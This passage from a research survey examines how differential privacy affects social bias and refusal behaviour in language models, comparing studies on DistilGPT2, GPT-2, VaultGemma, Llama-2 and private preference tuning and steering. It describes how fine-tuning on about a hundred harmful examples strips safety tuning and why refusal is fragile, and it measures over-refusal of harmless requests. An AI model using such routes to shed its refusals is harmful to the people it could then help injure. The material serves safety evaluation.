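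Developers can use training methods that reduce accuracy gaps between groups. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) combined DP with group-robust training, which gives more weight to whichever group the model currently handles worst. In sorting texts by topic, the combination balanced performance across groups better than standard training did, even with a strict privacy budget. Group-robust training needs group labels, as do separate clipping limits for each group.

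### Fine-tuning a text generator

Unlike a filter, a text generator can be biased in what it writes. Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small model with 82 million weights, on Wikipedia text, with and without DP. They then gave the models 468 pairs of prompts that differed only in a gendered word, such as "The woman should work as a" and "The man should work as a", and scored the toxicity of the responses. They also tested for stereotypes about race and religion using StereoSet, on which a score of 50 is neutral.

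| Model | Toxicity, male prompts | Toxicity, female prompts | Gap | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 3 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 60.1 |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 10 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 20 | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 58.2 |

The researchers conclude that DP amplifies gender, racial and religious bias, but the toxicity results support this more strongly than the StereoSet results. The toxicity gap after fine-tuning with DP was three to five times as large as after ordinary fine-tuning, and much larger than before any fine-tuning. On StereoSet, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's stereotype preference by about three points. DP prevented some or nearly all of that reduction, but no DP model ended up more stereotyped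 than the original.

The toxicity gap also grew as the privacy budget became looser, the opposite of what one would expect if stronger DP caused more bias. Gender bias generally declined across the researchers' six measures as the budget became looser, but with spikes that they think may come from the randomness of DP training.

The researchers attribute the increase to clipping, which shrinks the gradients of rare examples more. Here the rare examples would be statements that contradict a stereotype. To test this, they collected sentences with at least five female words and others with at least five male words. The female sentences had larger gradients, and the difference was greater with DP.

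This is suggestive, but sentences about women are not the same as sentences that contradict stereotypes. Another experiment also fits the explanation poorly. The researchers replaced male words with female ones in half of the text and did the reverse in the other half, then trained at ε = 50. The female half's gradients were 1.9% longer than the male half's with DP and 1.2% longer without it, which is a tiny change. The toxicity gap, however, was 0.098 with DP and 0.027 without it, so something besides gradient length probably contributed.

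Training settings are one possible explanation. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) re-examines a 2023 proposal that DP-SGD has unequal effects mainly when developers reuse settings that work well for ordinary training. Srivastava and colleagues used the same learning rate and a batch size of 16 for every model, which simplifies the comparison but may have favoured the model trained without differential privacy.

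### Counterfactual data augmentation

To reduce bias, Srivastava and colleagues use counterfactual data augmentation, which makes the training text more balanced before DP is applied. For each sentence with gendered words, a program adds a copy with those words swapped for their counterparts, so a text containing "A man works as a doctor" also includes "A woman works as a doctor". If the program does this for every such sentence, "she" and "he" occur equally often with "doctor", and neither version is the rare one with large gradients.

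The researchers used a list of 248 words and varied the share of the text they augmented from none to all. The more they augmented, the less DP increased the bias. The correlation was strongest for how often the model wrote male rather than female words (−0.97) and weakest for negative sentiment (−0.28), though each was calculated from only five levels of augmentation. In the experiment at ε = 50, augmentation lowered the toxicity gap from 0.098 to 0.065, which removed about half of the increase due to DP.

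Adding augmentation to DP training reduced bias without making the model less capable. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 57.8 with DP alone and 55.6 with DP and augmentation.

Augmentation works best for gender in English, where pronouns and many nouns come in pairs, though the word list includes odd pairs such as "governor" and "matron". There is no similar list for religion or race, where a stereotype often depends on the whole sentence. Augmentation can also weaken the privacy guarantee. A sentence and its altered copy both contain the same person's information, so if the developer counts them as two records, the guarantee for that person weakens from ε to 2ε. Treating the two as one record avoids this.

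### A private model that stayed as it was

Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023), in *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, combined DP with the same kind of augmentation but concluded that DP has a negligible effect on bias in language modelling. They fine-tuned GPT-2-medium on 3.6 million sentences from a collection of books by unpublished authors, training only about 393,000 added weights. They tested the model on StereoSet and on BEC-Pro, which has 5,400 sentences about people's jobs. BEC-Pro compares the probabilities that the model assigns to paired sentences such as "This man is a carpenter" and "This woman is a carpenter". A score of 50 is neutral, and a higher score means that the model more often assigns the higher probability to the male version.

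| Model | StereoSet | BEC-Pro | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 66.2 | 43.7 | not measured |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 66.5 | 59.1 | 17.8 |
| Augmentation only | 66.2 | 55.1 | 18.0 |
| DP only | 66.2 | 43.6 | 91.2 |
| DP and augmentation | 66.1 | 43.7 | 34.4 |

The model fine-tuned with DP has almost exactly the same bias scores as GPT-2 before fine-tuning. A third test, which measures how close gendered words are to words such as "career" and "family" inside the model, also gave nearly identical results, to the third decimal place. The DP model's perplexity of 91.2 suggests this is because it learned very little from the books. Each DP update used 256 pieces of text and each ordinary update used 16, so the DP model took a sixteenth as many steps over the same number of passes through the data, at the same learning rate. The experiment therefore cannot show how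 DP affects bias when the model does learn.

The StereoSet scores of Srivastava and colleagues help explain this result. Their model trained at ε = 3 also stayed within 0.1 points of its starting score, so strong DP kept both models close to where they began. DP looked harmful for DistilGPT2 because ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia had made that model less stereotyped. It looked harmless or even helpful for GPT-2 because ordinary fine-tuning on books moved that model from a slight preference for women in job sentences to a larger one for men. Whether DP fine-tuning appears to increase bias can therefore depend on how the private data would have changed the model without DP.

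Experiments on factual knowledge also suggest that DP fine-tuning preserves what a model learned in pretraining. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On topics covered in pretraining, accuracy did not differ significantly between DP and ordinary fine-tuning. On new topics, the DP models wrote fewer true statements. Stereotypes learned in pretraining would plausibly survive DP fine-tuning in the same way.

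Matzken and colleagues offer a reason to expect that DP does not amplify bias. Stereotypes are common in the data, unlike the rare groups that DP hurts in a classifier. The model has already learned these stereotypes, so their gradients should be short and clipping should leave them unchanged. This reasoning doesn't address the claim by Srivastava and colleagues, which concerns the rarer statements that could correct a stereotype. If the private data contain many such corrections, clipping could still slow the model's learning from them.

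Their leakage test is weak evidence that adding augmentation to DP improves privacy, because the attack did no better than random guessing on any model. The attack tried to identify which texts had been in the training data, and they set it to allow false alarms on up to 10% of the texts. Flagging texts at random at that rate would catch about 10% of the training texts. The attack caught 2.9% for the model trained with DP and augmentation, 5.8% for DP alone, and 6.0% for the model trained without DP.

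### A model pretrained with DP

A model fine-tuned with DP can keep stereotypes it learned in earlier training without DP. VaultGemma had no such earlier training because Google used DP from the first step. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares VaultGemma (ε = 2, one billion weights) with two models trained without DP, Gemma 3 (one billion weights) and Gemma 2 (two billion). All three are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

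They first measured bias from probabilities, without letting the models write anything. For a sentence s of |s| tokens, they calculated

ℓ(s) = (1 / |s|) × Σ log P(wₜ | earlier tokens),

which is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token wₜ. If the stereotyped version of a sentence has the higher ℓ, the model scores one stereotyped choice. The table gives the percentage of stereotyped choices, with 50 as neutral:

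| Test | VaultGemma 1B (DP) | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, missing word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias type 1 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias type 2 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of similar sentences, one with a stereotype and one without, covering nine kinds of bias. WinoBias tests whether a model links jobs to genders, using sentences that differ only in a pronoun. The grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to in type 2 sentences, but not in type 1 sentences such as "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because she was running late".

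VaultGemma had the lowest stereotype preference on four of the five tests. The difference on WinoBias type 1 is large for a test of 396 items, where chance would typically move a score by about 2.5 points. The difference from Gemma 3 on the first StereoSet test is only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. The benefit varied by topic. On CrowS-Pairs, VaultGemma scored 55.4 for race and Gemma 3 scored 61.9, but both scored 62.8 for religion. For sexual orientation, VaultGemma still preferred the stereotype 78% of the time.

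### From probabilities to written text

VaultGemma's advantage was less consistent when Tenorio and colleagues had the models generate text. They took prompts that mention men or women, or white or Black people, from the BOLD and HolisticBias collections, and had each model continue them for up to 50 tokens. A classifier rated the regard that the text showed for the group, and a word-based tool scored its overall sentiment. The gap in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two groups' shares of texts rated positive, neutral and negative, so zero means equal treatment.

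| Measure and prompts | VaultGemma 1B (DP) | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regard, gender, BOLD | 0.75 | 5.36 | 3.98 |
| Regard, gender, HolisticBias | 2.35 | 0.90 | 1.96 |
| Regard, race, BOLD | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.34 |
| Regard, race, HolisticBias | 3.37 | 4.28 | 4.95 |
| Sentiment, gender, BOLD | 2.60 | 6.46 | 2.25 |
| Sentiment, gender, HolisticBias | 2.15 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment, race, BOLD | 3.09 | 2.80 | 3.81 |
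| Sentiment, race, HolisticBias | 1.73 | 1.68 | 2.12 |

VaultGemma had the smallest gap on three of the four regard comparisons but on none of the four sentiment comparisons. On the HolisticBias prompts, 3.0% of its texts about Black people and 2.2% of those about white people were toxic, compared with 5.3% and 3.2% for Gemma 3. On BOLD, almost none of the models' texts were toxic.

Bias measured from a model's probabilities can differ from bias in the text it writes. The sentence tests count which sentence has the higher probability and ignore the size of the difference. A stereotyped sentence with a log-probability of −3.10 against −3.11 for its alternative counts the same as one with −2 against −5, so a slight shift in the probabilities can change many choices without noticeably changing what the model writes. The test sentences are also fixed in advance, and the model might never produce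 either one. In generated text, the result depends on how tokens are sampled, and a sentiment tool scores the tone of a passage even when it contains no stereotype.

Poor writing can also make bias harder to measure in models fine-tuned with DP. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five models on three text collections and found that the models trained under stronger privacy wrote texts that were at least 77% shorter and at least 9% less grammatically correct. Shorter texts have less room for stereotypes, and garbled text may confuse the classifier used to detect them. Srivastava and colleagues report that their DP models sometimes wrote nonsense in longer passages, so their toxicity scores partly reflect damaged text.

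The quality of generated text also affects people when organisations use it in place of real records. *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains* (2024) reports that, in tests with healthcare and child protection records, the synthetic text was less useful than the original and caused group fairness problems.

Two of Tenorio and colleagues' test formats gave almost no information. In the first, the models answered multiple-choice questions from the BBQ benchmark, where the text sometimes gives too little information to identify the right person. When the text stated the answer clearly, VaultGemma chose it 31% to 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Its stereotype score was close to 50, as it would be for random answers. The 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 chose the clearly stated answer only 45% to 50% of the time.

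In the second format, the models predicted facts about people from a short description, such as whether they earned more than $50,000. With four worked examples chosen to balance race and income, Gemma 3 was right 66% of the time, and its error rates for Black and white people differed by 12 points. VaultGemma's error rates differed by only 5 points, but it was right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its smaller gap is therefore not evidence that it is fairer, just as the improved equalised odds were not evidence that the toxicity filter was fairer.

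### Weaker stereotypes or a weaker model

VaultGemma's lower stereotype scores could also reflect its lower ability. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP limits memorisation of frequent pairings between groups and stereotyped traits in the training data. But DP best preserves patterns that occur in many thousands of texts. If DP affected stereotypes directly, it would probably weaken the model's learning of the rarer counter-stereotypical statements more, which would raise the scores.

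The scores give some support to the view that VaultGemma is simply less capable. On StereoSet's next-sentence test, Gemma 2 recognised a meaningful continuation 90.3% of the time, Gemma 3 88.5% and VaultGemma 86.9%. Their stereotype scores fall in the same order. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, both trained without differential privacy, differed by 3.5 points in stereotype preference, more than the 2.1 points between Gemma 3 and VaultGemma.

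The WinoBias results support the same conclusion. In type 1 sentences, a model has to combine several clues to work out whom the pronoun refers to, and a model that cannot do this scores about 50 regardless of what it has learned about jobs and gender. In type 2 sentences, where the grammar shows whom the pronoun refers to, VaultGemma chose the stereotyped version as often as the other models did. This suggests that it has learned the same associations between jobs and genders but uses them less when the sentence is harder to interpret. Tenorio and colleagues instead see the difference as a sign that DP weakens stereotypes and leaves grammar intact. But a model relying on grammar alone should not prefer the stereotype in type 2, and all three models scored about 62 there.

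On CrowS-Pairs, the three models scored between 97.7 and 98.0 for basic language ability, yet VaultGemma's stereotype score was about five points lower than Gemma 3's. Lower ability of the kind this measure detects therefore cannot explain the difference, although a model can do well on the measure without understanding much.

The loss is larger on harder tests. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 50.3% for Gemma 2. They also found that DP fine-tuning flattens a model's predictions, spreading probability across more possible next tokens. Flattening all the probabilities evenly would probably not explain weaker stereotypes, because it would keep the tokens in the same order and the stereotype tests depend mainly on order.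 In the same experiments, DP changed the order on new topics, where the models also made more errors, but not on topics from pretraining. Nobody has yet checked whether this reordering accounts for VaultGemma's stereotype scores.

The comparison models differ from VaultGemma in more than DP. Gemma 3 has the same number of weights but belongs to a later generation with different training data. Gemma 2 has the same mixture of data but twice as many weights. Isolating the effect of DP would require a one-billion-weight model trained on VaultGemma's data with the same recipe but without DP, which Tenorio and colleagues did not have. A comparison with an ordinary model of equal ability would also be useful. *VaultGemma* identifies one candidate, the largest version of GPT-2 from 2019, which has similar benchmark results but much older training data.

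### Different biases and different stages of training

Much of the apparent contradiction between the studies arises because they measured different things. Islam and colleagues measured unequal accuracy by testing how well a classifier judges comments about each group, while the other three studies used sentence tests to measure stereotype preference. A model could have a lower stereotype preference and also judge small groups less accurately, if DP prevented it from learning much about them. Tenorio and colleagues tried to measure both in the same models, but their classification results were too close to chance to show whether this happens.

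The stage of training also matters, partly because pretraining can use much larger batches than fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* gives an average pretraining batch of about 518,000 sequences, with noise σ of 0.61, over 100,000 updates. A kind of text that makes up one sequence in 10,000 would appear about 52 times per batch, so its signal could reach about 84 times the noise (52 divided by σ). With the batches of 16 that Srivastava and colleagues used, such text would appear in about one update in 600. A model trained with DP is much more likely to learn rare statements that contradict a stereotype when the batch is half a million, so an increase in bias during small-scale fine-tuning does not imply one during pretraining.

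Turning VaultGemma into a chatbot would require fine-tuning, which could also change its scores. In Matzken and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on books moved GPT-2's BEC-Pro score by 15 points, three times VaultGemma's advantage over Gemma 3 on CrowS-Pairs.

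## Refusal in language models trained with differential privacy

A hospital that uses DP to fine-tune a chatbot on patient records could damage the chatbot's existing ability to refuse harmful requests. A chatbot company might instead apply DP to the safety tuning itself, because the prompts and ratings used in that tuning also come from real people, but the model might then not learn to refuse properly. Researchers have published more on the second problem, though they have rarely measured how often the models refuse.

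### Harmless fine-tuning and refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal without any privacy technique, so a fair test of DP has to separate the two effects. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) made this problem widely known. In its experiments, fine-tuning on a hundred or fewer harmful examples removed most of the safety tuning from two models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, although developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, also raised its harmfulness scores.

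*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed reasons why further training can weaken refusal. Safety tuning may mostly change the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that starts with "Sure" instead of "I cannot" tends to carry on and answer. Refusal may also depend on a small share of the weights. Pretraining also uses far more text than safety tuning, so further training may quickly move the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

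The effect was less uniform in more recent tests. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on harmless tasks and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. For each task, the researchers chose the version of the model that did the task best, as a developer probably would. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, classified as harmful.

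| Fine-tuning task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Maths word problems | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Harmful replies became more common in 11 of the 16 cases, usually by a few points, but three of the four tasks made Qwen 4B much safer. The two largest rises are at least partly measurement errors. Training on multiple-choice science led the Qwen models to answer even harmful questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

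The harm also tended to peak after the first or second pass through the data and then decline. This could matter for DP, because a fixed privacy budget may force a developer to stop training early.

Training settings can matter as much as the data. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe replies from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps, without making the model less useful. They counted unsafe replies by keyword matching, which looks for set phrases and can misjudge unusually worded replies. They also found that keeping a running average of the weights during training, which changes more slowly than the weights themselves, preserved the original model's safety.

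Developers usually have to change some of the same settings to train with DP. In the GPT-2 experiment by Matzken and colleagues, for example, the DP model took far fewer training steps. If such a model refused more or less often than one trained without DP, the settings could be the cause, rather than clipping or noise.

### Two predictions about fine-tuning with DP

DP may protect refusal by keeping the model close to its safe starting point. Clipping limits how far each example can move the weights, and the two text generators that researchers fine-tuned with strong DP kept almost exactly their original stereotype scores. Developers sometimes limit weight changes on purpose to preserve safety. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses methods that keep the weights within a small neighbourhood of the safety-tuned model's. DP-SGD limits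 the length of each step, but it sets no such boundary and never pulls the weights back, so a model can still drift a long way over many steps.

The opposite prediction is that noise damages refusal because refusal is fragile. DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains, including any that refusal depends on.

A rough calculation shows how both could be partly right. Suppose a developer trains d = 10 million weights for T = 1,000 steps, with batches of B = 256, noise σ = 0.8 and clipping limit C = 1. Measure distances in units of the learning rate. Then:

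- The noise moves each weight by about σC√T / B = 0.1 over the whole run.
- Across all the weights, this adds up to a distance of about 0.1 × √d, or 312.
- The clipped gradients can move the weights by at most CT = 1,000, if they all point the same way.

The noise therefore moves the model a long way overall, but in a random direction. Along any one direction chosen in advance, such as the one that most weakens refusal, it moves the model by only about 0.1. If the private examples consistently push in that direction with 1% of the maximum force, they move the model by 10, a hundred times as far. So if refusal depends on one or a few directions, the content of the private data should matter more than the noise, but the noise could matter more if small changes in many directions can disrupt refusal. This calculation ignores how the gradients change as the model learns.

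Clipping might also help when harmful examples are hidden in the private data. A safety-tuned model gives harmful replies a low probability, so these examples should have large gradients, which clipping shrinks most. If 100 of 20,000 examples were harmful, each batch would contain about 1.3 of them on average, so their signal in one update could be at most about 1.6 times the noise. That would probably make the 2023 attack harder, though a consistent signal could still build up over many steps.

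### A Llama-2 model fine-tuned at ε = 8

There appears to be only one direct test of refusal in a language model fine-tuned with DP. As part of a wider study of side effects, Meng, Cong and colleagues compared two publicly released versions of the seven-billion-weight Llama-2. Both were fine-tuned for four passes over cases from the European Court of Human Rights, one with DP at ε = 8 and one without. The table also includes their results for plain Llama-2. Higher scores are worse in every row.

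| Measure | Plain Llama-2 | Fine-tuned without DP | Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused (misuse rate) | 0.691 | 0.728 | 0.851 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.855 |
| Toxicity of replies | 0.210 | 0.134 | 0.132 |
| Errors in recognising stereotypes | 0.455 | 0.567 | 0.569 |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.162 |
| Stereotyped questions not refused | 0.360 | 0.537 | 0.720 |

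The researchers report that the rise in the misuse rate is statistically significant. The DP model's misuse rate is further from plain Llama-2's than the ordinary fine-tuned model's is, which at first seems to contradict the prediction that DP keeps a model near its starting point.

However, the starting model probably had little refusal to lose. The paper does not specify whether it was safety-tuned, but the ordinary fine-tuned model's misuse rate of 0.728 is close to plain Llama-2's 0.691. Another model in the same study, fine-tuned from the safety-tuned chat version of Llama-2, has a misuse rate of 0.024.

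The scores for harmless requests give another reason for doubt. The refusal classifier marked about 80% of plain Llama-2's replies to harmless questions as refusals, but only about 31% of its replies to harmful ones. A model that could tell the two apart would refuse harmful questions more often, as the chat-based model does (about 98%, compared with 10% for harmless ones). A model without safety tuning often continues a question with more questions or loosely related text, and the classifier may be mistaking some of this text for refusal. In that case, the rise from 0.728 to 0.851 would mean that DP changed the kind of text the model writes rather than weakening a refusal habit. Toxicity, which does not depend on the refusal classifier, was almost the same in both fine-tuned models.

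The same doubt applies to the stereotyped questions in the last row, because those results also rely on the refusal classifier. Agreement with stereotypes is easier to interpret. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it from 19.0% to 13.6%, and the DP model's rate was 16.2%. This resembles the result for DistilGPT2, where DP prevented part of the reduction in stereotype preference seen with ordinary fine-tuning.

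Each score is an average over five runs, but the runs differed only in the random sampling of replies. The researchers tested one DP model and one ordinary model, so their significance test cannot show whether training a second DP model would give the same result. The experiment with 50 private image classifiers showed that randomness in training alone can considerably change results for individual classes.

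The hospital's question therefore remains almost untested. A better experiment would fine-tune a chat model on the same harmless data with and without DP, using the same batch size and number of steps. It would then measure both models' replies to harmful and harmless requests.

A developer who finds that DP fine-tuning has weakened refusal could repeat the safety tuning afterwards on public examples. The model's privacy guarantee would still hold, because it survives any further processing that does not use the private data again. The extra tuning might undo some of what the model learned from the private data, and its effect on refusal would still need testing.

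### False statements

DP also changes the quality of a model's text, which can alter a refusal score even if the model's willingness to refuse stays the same. One such change is the increase in false statements that Ramesh and colleagues found with GPT-J. The table gives the percentage of claims that a checking program judged correct in articles the model wrote on topics from the fine-tuning data:

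| Model | Articles about AI | Articles about science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The AI articles cover products and models that mostly did not exist when GPT-J's pretraining data were collected, so the model had to learn about them from the fine-tuning data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 4.8 points. Fine-tuning with DP raised it by 0.9 points at ε = 16. At ε = 8, accuracy was slightly lower than before fine-tuning, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

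Because the checking program can make mistakes, five computer science graduate students also rated claims from 30 articles about AI. Among the better articles, the average accuracy score was 0.51 without DP and 0.43 at ε = 16. The share of claims that the source article supported fell more, from 0.54 to 0.32. Among the worse articles, accuracy was about equally low for both models.

Repeating a fact in the training data helps a DP model learn it, but sometimes not enough. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated some of them up to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even after 900 repetitions. Their DP models also tended to repeat the same false claims instead of making a different mistake each time.

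False statements can distort the results of even a test that scores harm instead of counting refusals. The scoring model may well rate a confident bomb recipe as harmful even if the recipe would not work. A DP model could therefore look as dangerous as an ordinary one while giving less useful help. A plausible but wrong recipe could still injure someone who tries it, however.

Models fine-tuned with DP make flatter predictions, which could affect refusal more directly. Flattening is somewhat like raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Suppose a safety-tuned model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 would increase the share of replies that start some other way from 2% to nearly 5%. If safety tuning mostly affects the first few tokens, many of those replies would go on to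 answer the request.

If DP only makes a model less certain about refusing, refusal remains the most probable response, and the model would still refuse if it always chose the most probable token. A researcher could therefore run the same test with and without random sampling to find out whether DP had removed the preference for refusing or only weakened it. Ramesh and colleagues found that DP did not change how tokens ranked by probability on topics from pretraining, but safety tuning comes later, so its effects may be less stable.

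### Short and ungrammatical replies

DP models also generate shorter texts. In the results that Çano and Habernal discuss in detail, the largest drop was for the model Bloom on interviews about causes of death, from 184 tokens without DP to 31 at ε = 1 (83%). The smallest was for Bloom on online posts about mental health, from 145 tokens to 82 (43%). Their headline figure of "at least 77%" overstates the loss because it divides this smallest drop by the length of the shorter text.

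DP affected grammar less than length. On the online posts, the average grammar score of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 0.58 without DP to 0.53 at ε = 1. The largest drop was on book summaries, where Bloom's score fell from 0.25 to 0.15, although the original summaries scored only 0.26.

Shorter replies could make a model look safer. A harmful answer of 31 tokens has little room for detailed instructions, so a harm-scoring model may rate it below the threshold. The misuse rate would probably not change, since a short answer is still not a refusal. Grammatical errors could make a model look less safe if a classifier or keyword list fails to recognise a garbled refusal. The single-letter replies of the Qwen models show that a harm judge can also rate nonsense as harmful.

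Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the replies' perplexity with a separate language model, alongside their safety. High perplexity suggests incoherent text, which researchers can then check by hand. This would catch the single letters and much of the garbled text, but not the fluent falsehoods. In the Llama-2 comparison, reading a sample of the replies would also show whether the classifier was detecting refusals at all.

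### Learning from people's preferences with DP

A company that applies DP to safety tuning has to teach refusal through clipped and noisy updates. Much safety tuning uses preference data, where each example contains a prompt x, two replies, and a person's choice between them. The prompts may mention someone's health or identity, and the choices may reveal the beliefs of the person who made them.

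Developers often assume that each reply y has a hidden quality score r(x, y), called its reward, and that people prefer reply a to reply b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))).

The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 88% when a's reward is 2 higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer first trains a reward model to estimate r and then trains the language model to write replies with high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the other one. If the preferred replies to harmful requests are refusals, the model learns to refuse.

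Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, applied DP to both methods. They replaced DP-SGD's simple update with one based on AdamW, a common training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They then collected replies to 300 prompts and scored them with an existing reward model. The table gives the average scores for DPO, where higher is better:

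| Privacy budget ε | Llama 8B | DeepSeek 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| No DP | 1.87 | 1.64 | 1.45 |

At ε = 0, the private data can have no effect on the model, so the first row is a baseline. Ordinary DPO raised Llama's score 0.27 points above it. Llama kept about 38% of that gain at ε = 2 and all of it at ε = 3. GPT-2 kept 44% of its gain at ε = 2 and 91% at ε = 3. At ε = 1, all three models scored below the baseline, so the noise lowered their scores more than the preference data raised them.

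These results would be encouraging, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers attribute the baseline scores to random updates, but it is unclear why a model trained only on noise would beat one that also learned something from the data. They also describe their privacy accounting in two different ways. Their pseudocode clips the average gradient of a whole batch, whereas DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately. Clipping the average can give a valid guarantee, but it requires much more noise, so it is surprising that the scores at ε = 3 match those from ordinary training.

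The scores also provide little evidence about refusal. The test prompts covered factual knowledge, reasoning, summaries and creative writing, so a model could do well on them and still answer every harmful request. The reward model may score safe replies somewhat higher, but nobody can separate that effect from its higher scores for helpful replies.

Models trained with DP would probably still refuse harmful requests in general, because safety-tuning data contain many examples of refusal and DP preserves common patterns best. They are more likely to lose refusals of unusual requests. Suppose one example in 500 concerns a particular kind of poison. With batches of 256, such an example would appear about once every two updates, so with σ = 0.8 its average signal would be at most about 0.6 times the noise. The model might still refuse these requests if they resemble more common ones. To detect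 such gaps, a test would need to measure the misuse rate for each type of request.

### Steering a model towards refusal

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A developer adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations while it writes. Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, developed a version with DP and tested it on seven behaviours, including refusal. It works as follows:

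1. Take a private set of questions, each with a reply that shows the desired behaviour and one that shows the opposite, such as a refusal and an answer to "How can I steal money online?".
2. Run the model on both replies and subtract the activations for the undesired reply from those for the desired one. Call the difference dᵢ.
3. Clip and rescale each difference to a length of at most 1: d̄ᵢ = dᵢ / max(C, ‖dᵢ‖).
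4. Average the differences and add random noise to every entry of the result.
5. Add the resulting vector to the model's activations whenever it writes a reply.

The researchers repeated this for five middle layers of the model and added up the privacy losses. The model can then answer any number of questions without further privacy loss, because it never uses the private examples again. The guarantee is stronger for larger datasets, since each example has less influence on the average. The total was ε = 4.7 for refusal, with 408 examples, and ε = 2.0 for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy), with 1,000 examples.

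The other part of the guarantee, δ, is looser. They set it to 1/(5n) for each layer, where n is the number of examples, so the total over five layers is 1/n, or 1 in 408 for refusal. A method that published one randomly chosen person's record could meet that standard. Gaussian noise does not leak data in this way, so their method is safer than the formal guarantee suggests.

GPT-4 then rated replies from the chat version of Llama-2 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means complete refusal. The model scored 7.86 without steering, 7.98 with ordinary steering and 7.88 with private steering, so DP removed 0.10 of the 0.12 points gained from ordinary steering. The chat model already refused most harmful requests, which left little room to measure the effect of steering, with or without DP. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, private steering did better than ordinary steering for some models.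 The researchers think the noise may have happened to push those models in a better direction.

The noise is large for such a small effect. Llama-2 has 4,096 activations at each layer, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each gives a random vector of length about 1.3. This is longer than the average difference between the replies, which has a length of at most 1. But the noise typically amounts to only about 0.02 along the direction of refusal because, as in the calculation for fine-tuning, random changes spread over thousands of directions hardly affect any particular one.

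Steering the chat model towards refusal lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 63.6 to 59.5, and private steering lowered it to 58.3, so most of the drop came from steering itself rather than from DP. Goel and colleagues also compared versions of the Qwen model with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and found that private steering fell less far behind ordinary steering as the models grew. They suggest that larger models depend less on the private examples because they have already learned enough about the desired behaviour.

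They did not test whether steering made the models refuse more harmless requests, a likely side effect of pushing every reply towards refusal.

### Synthetic preference data

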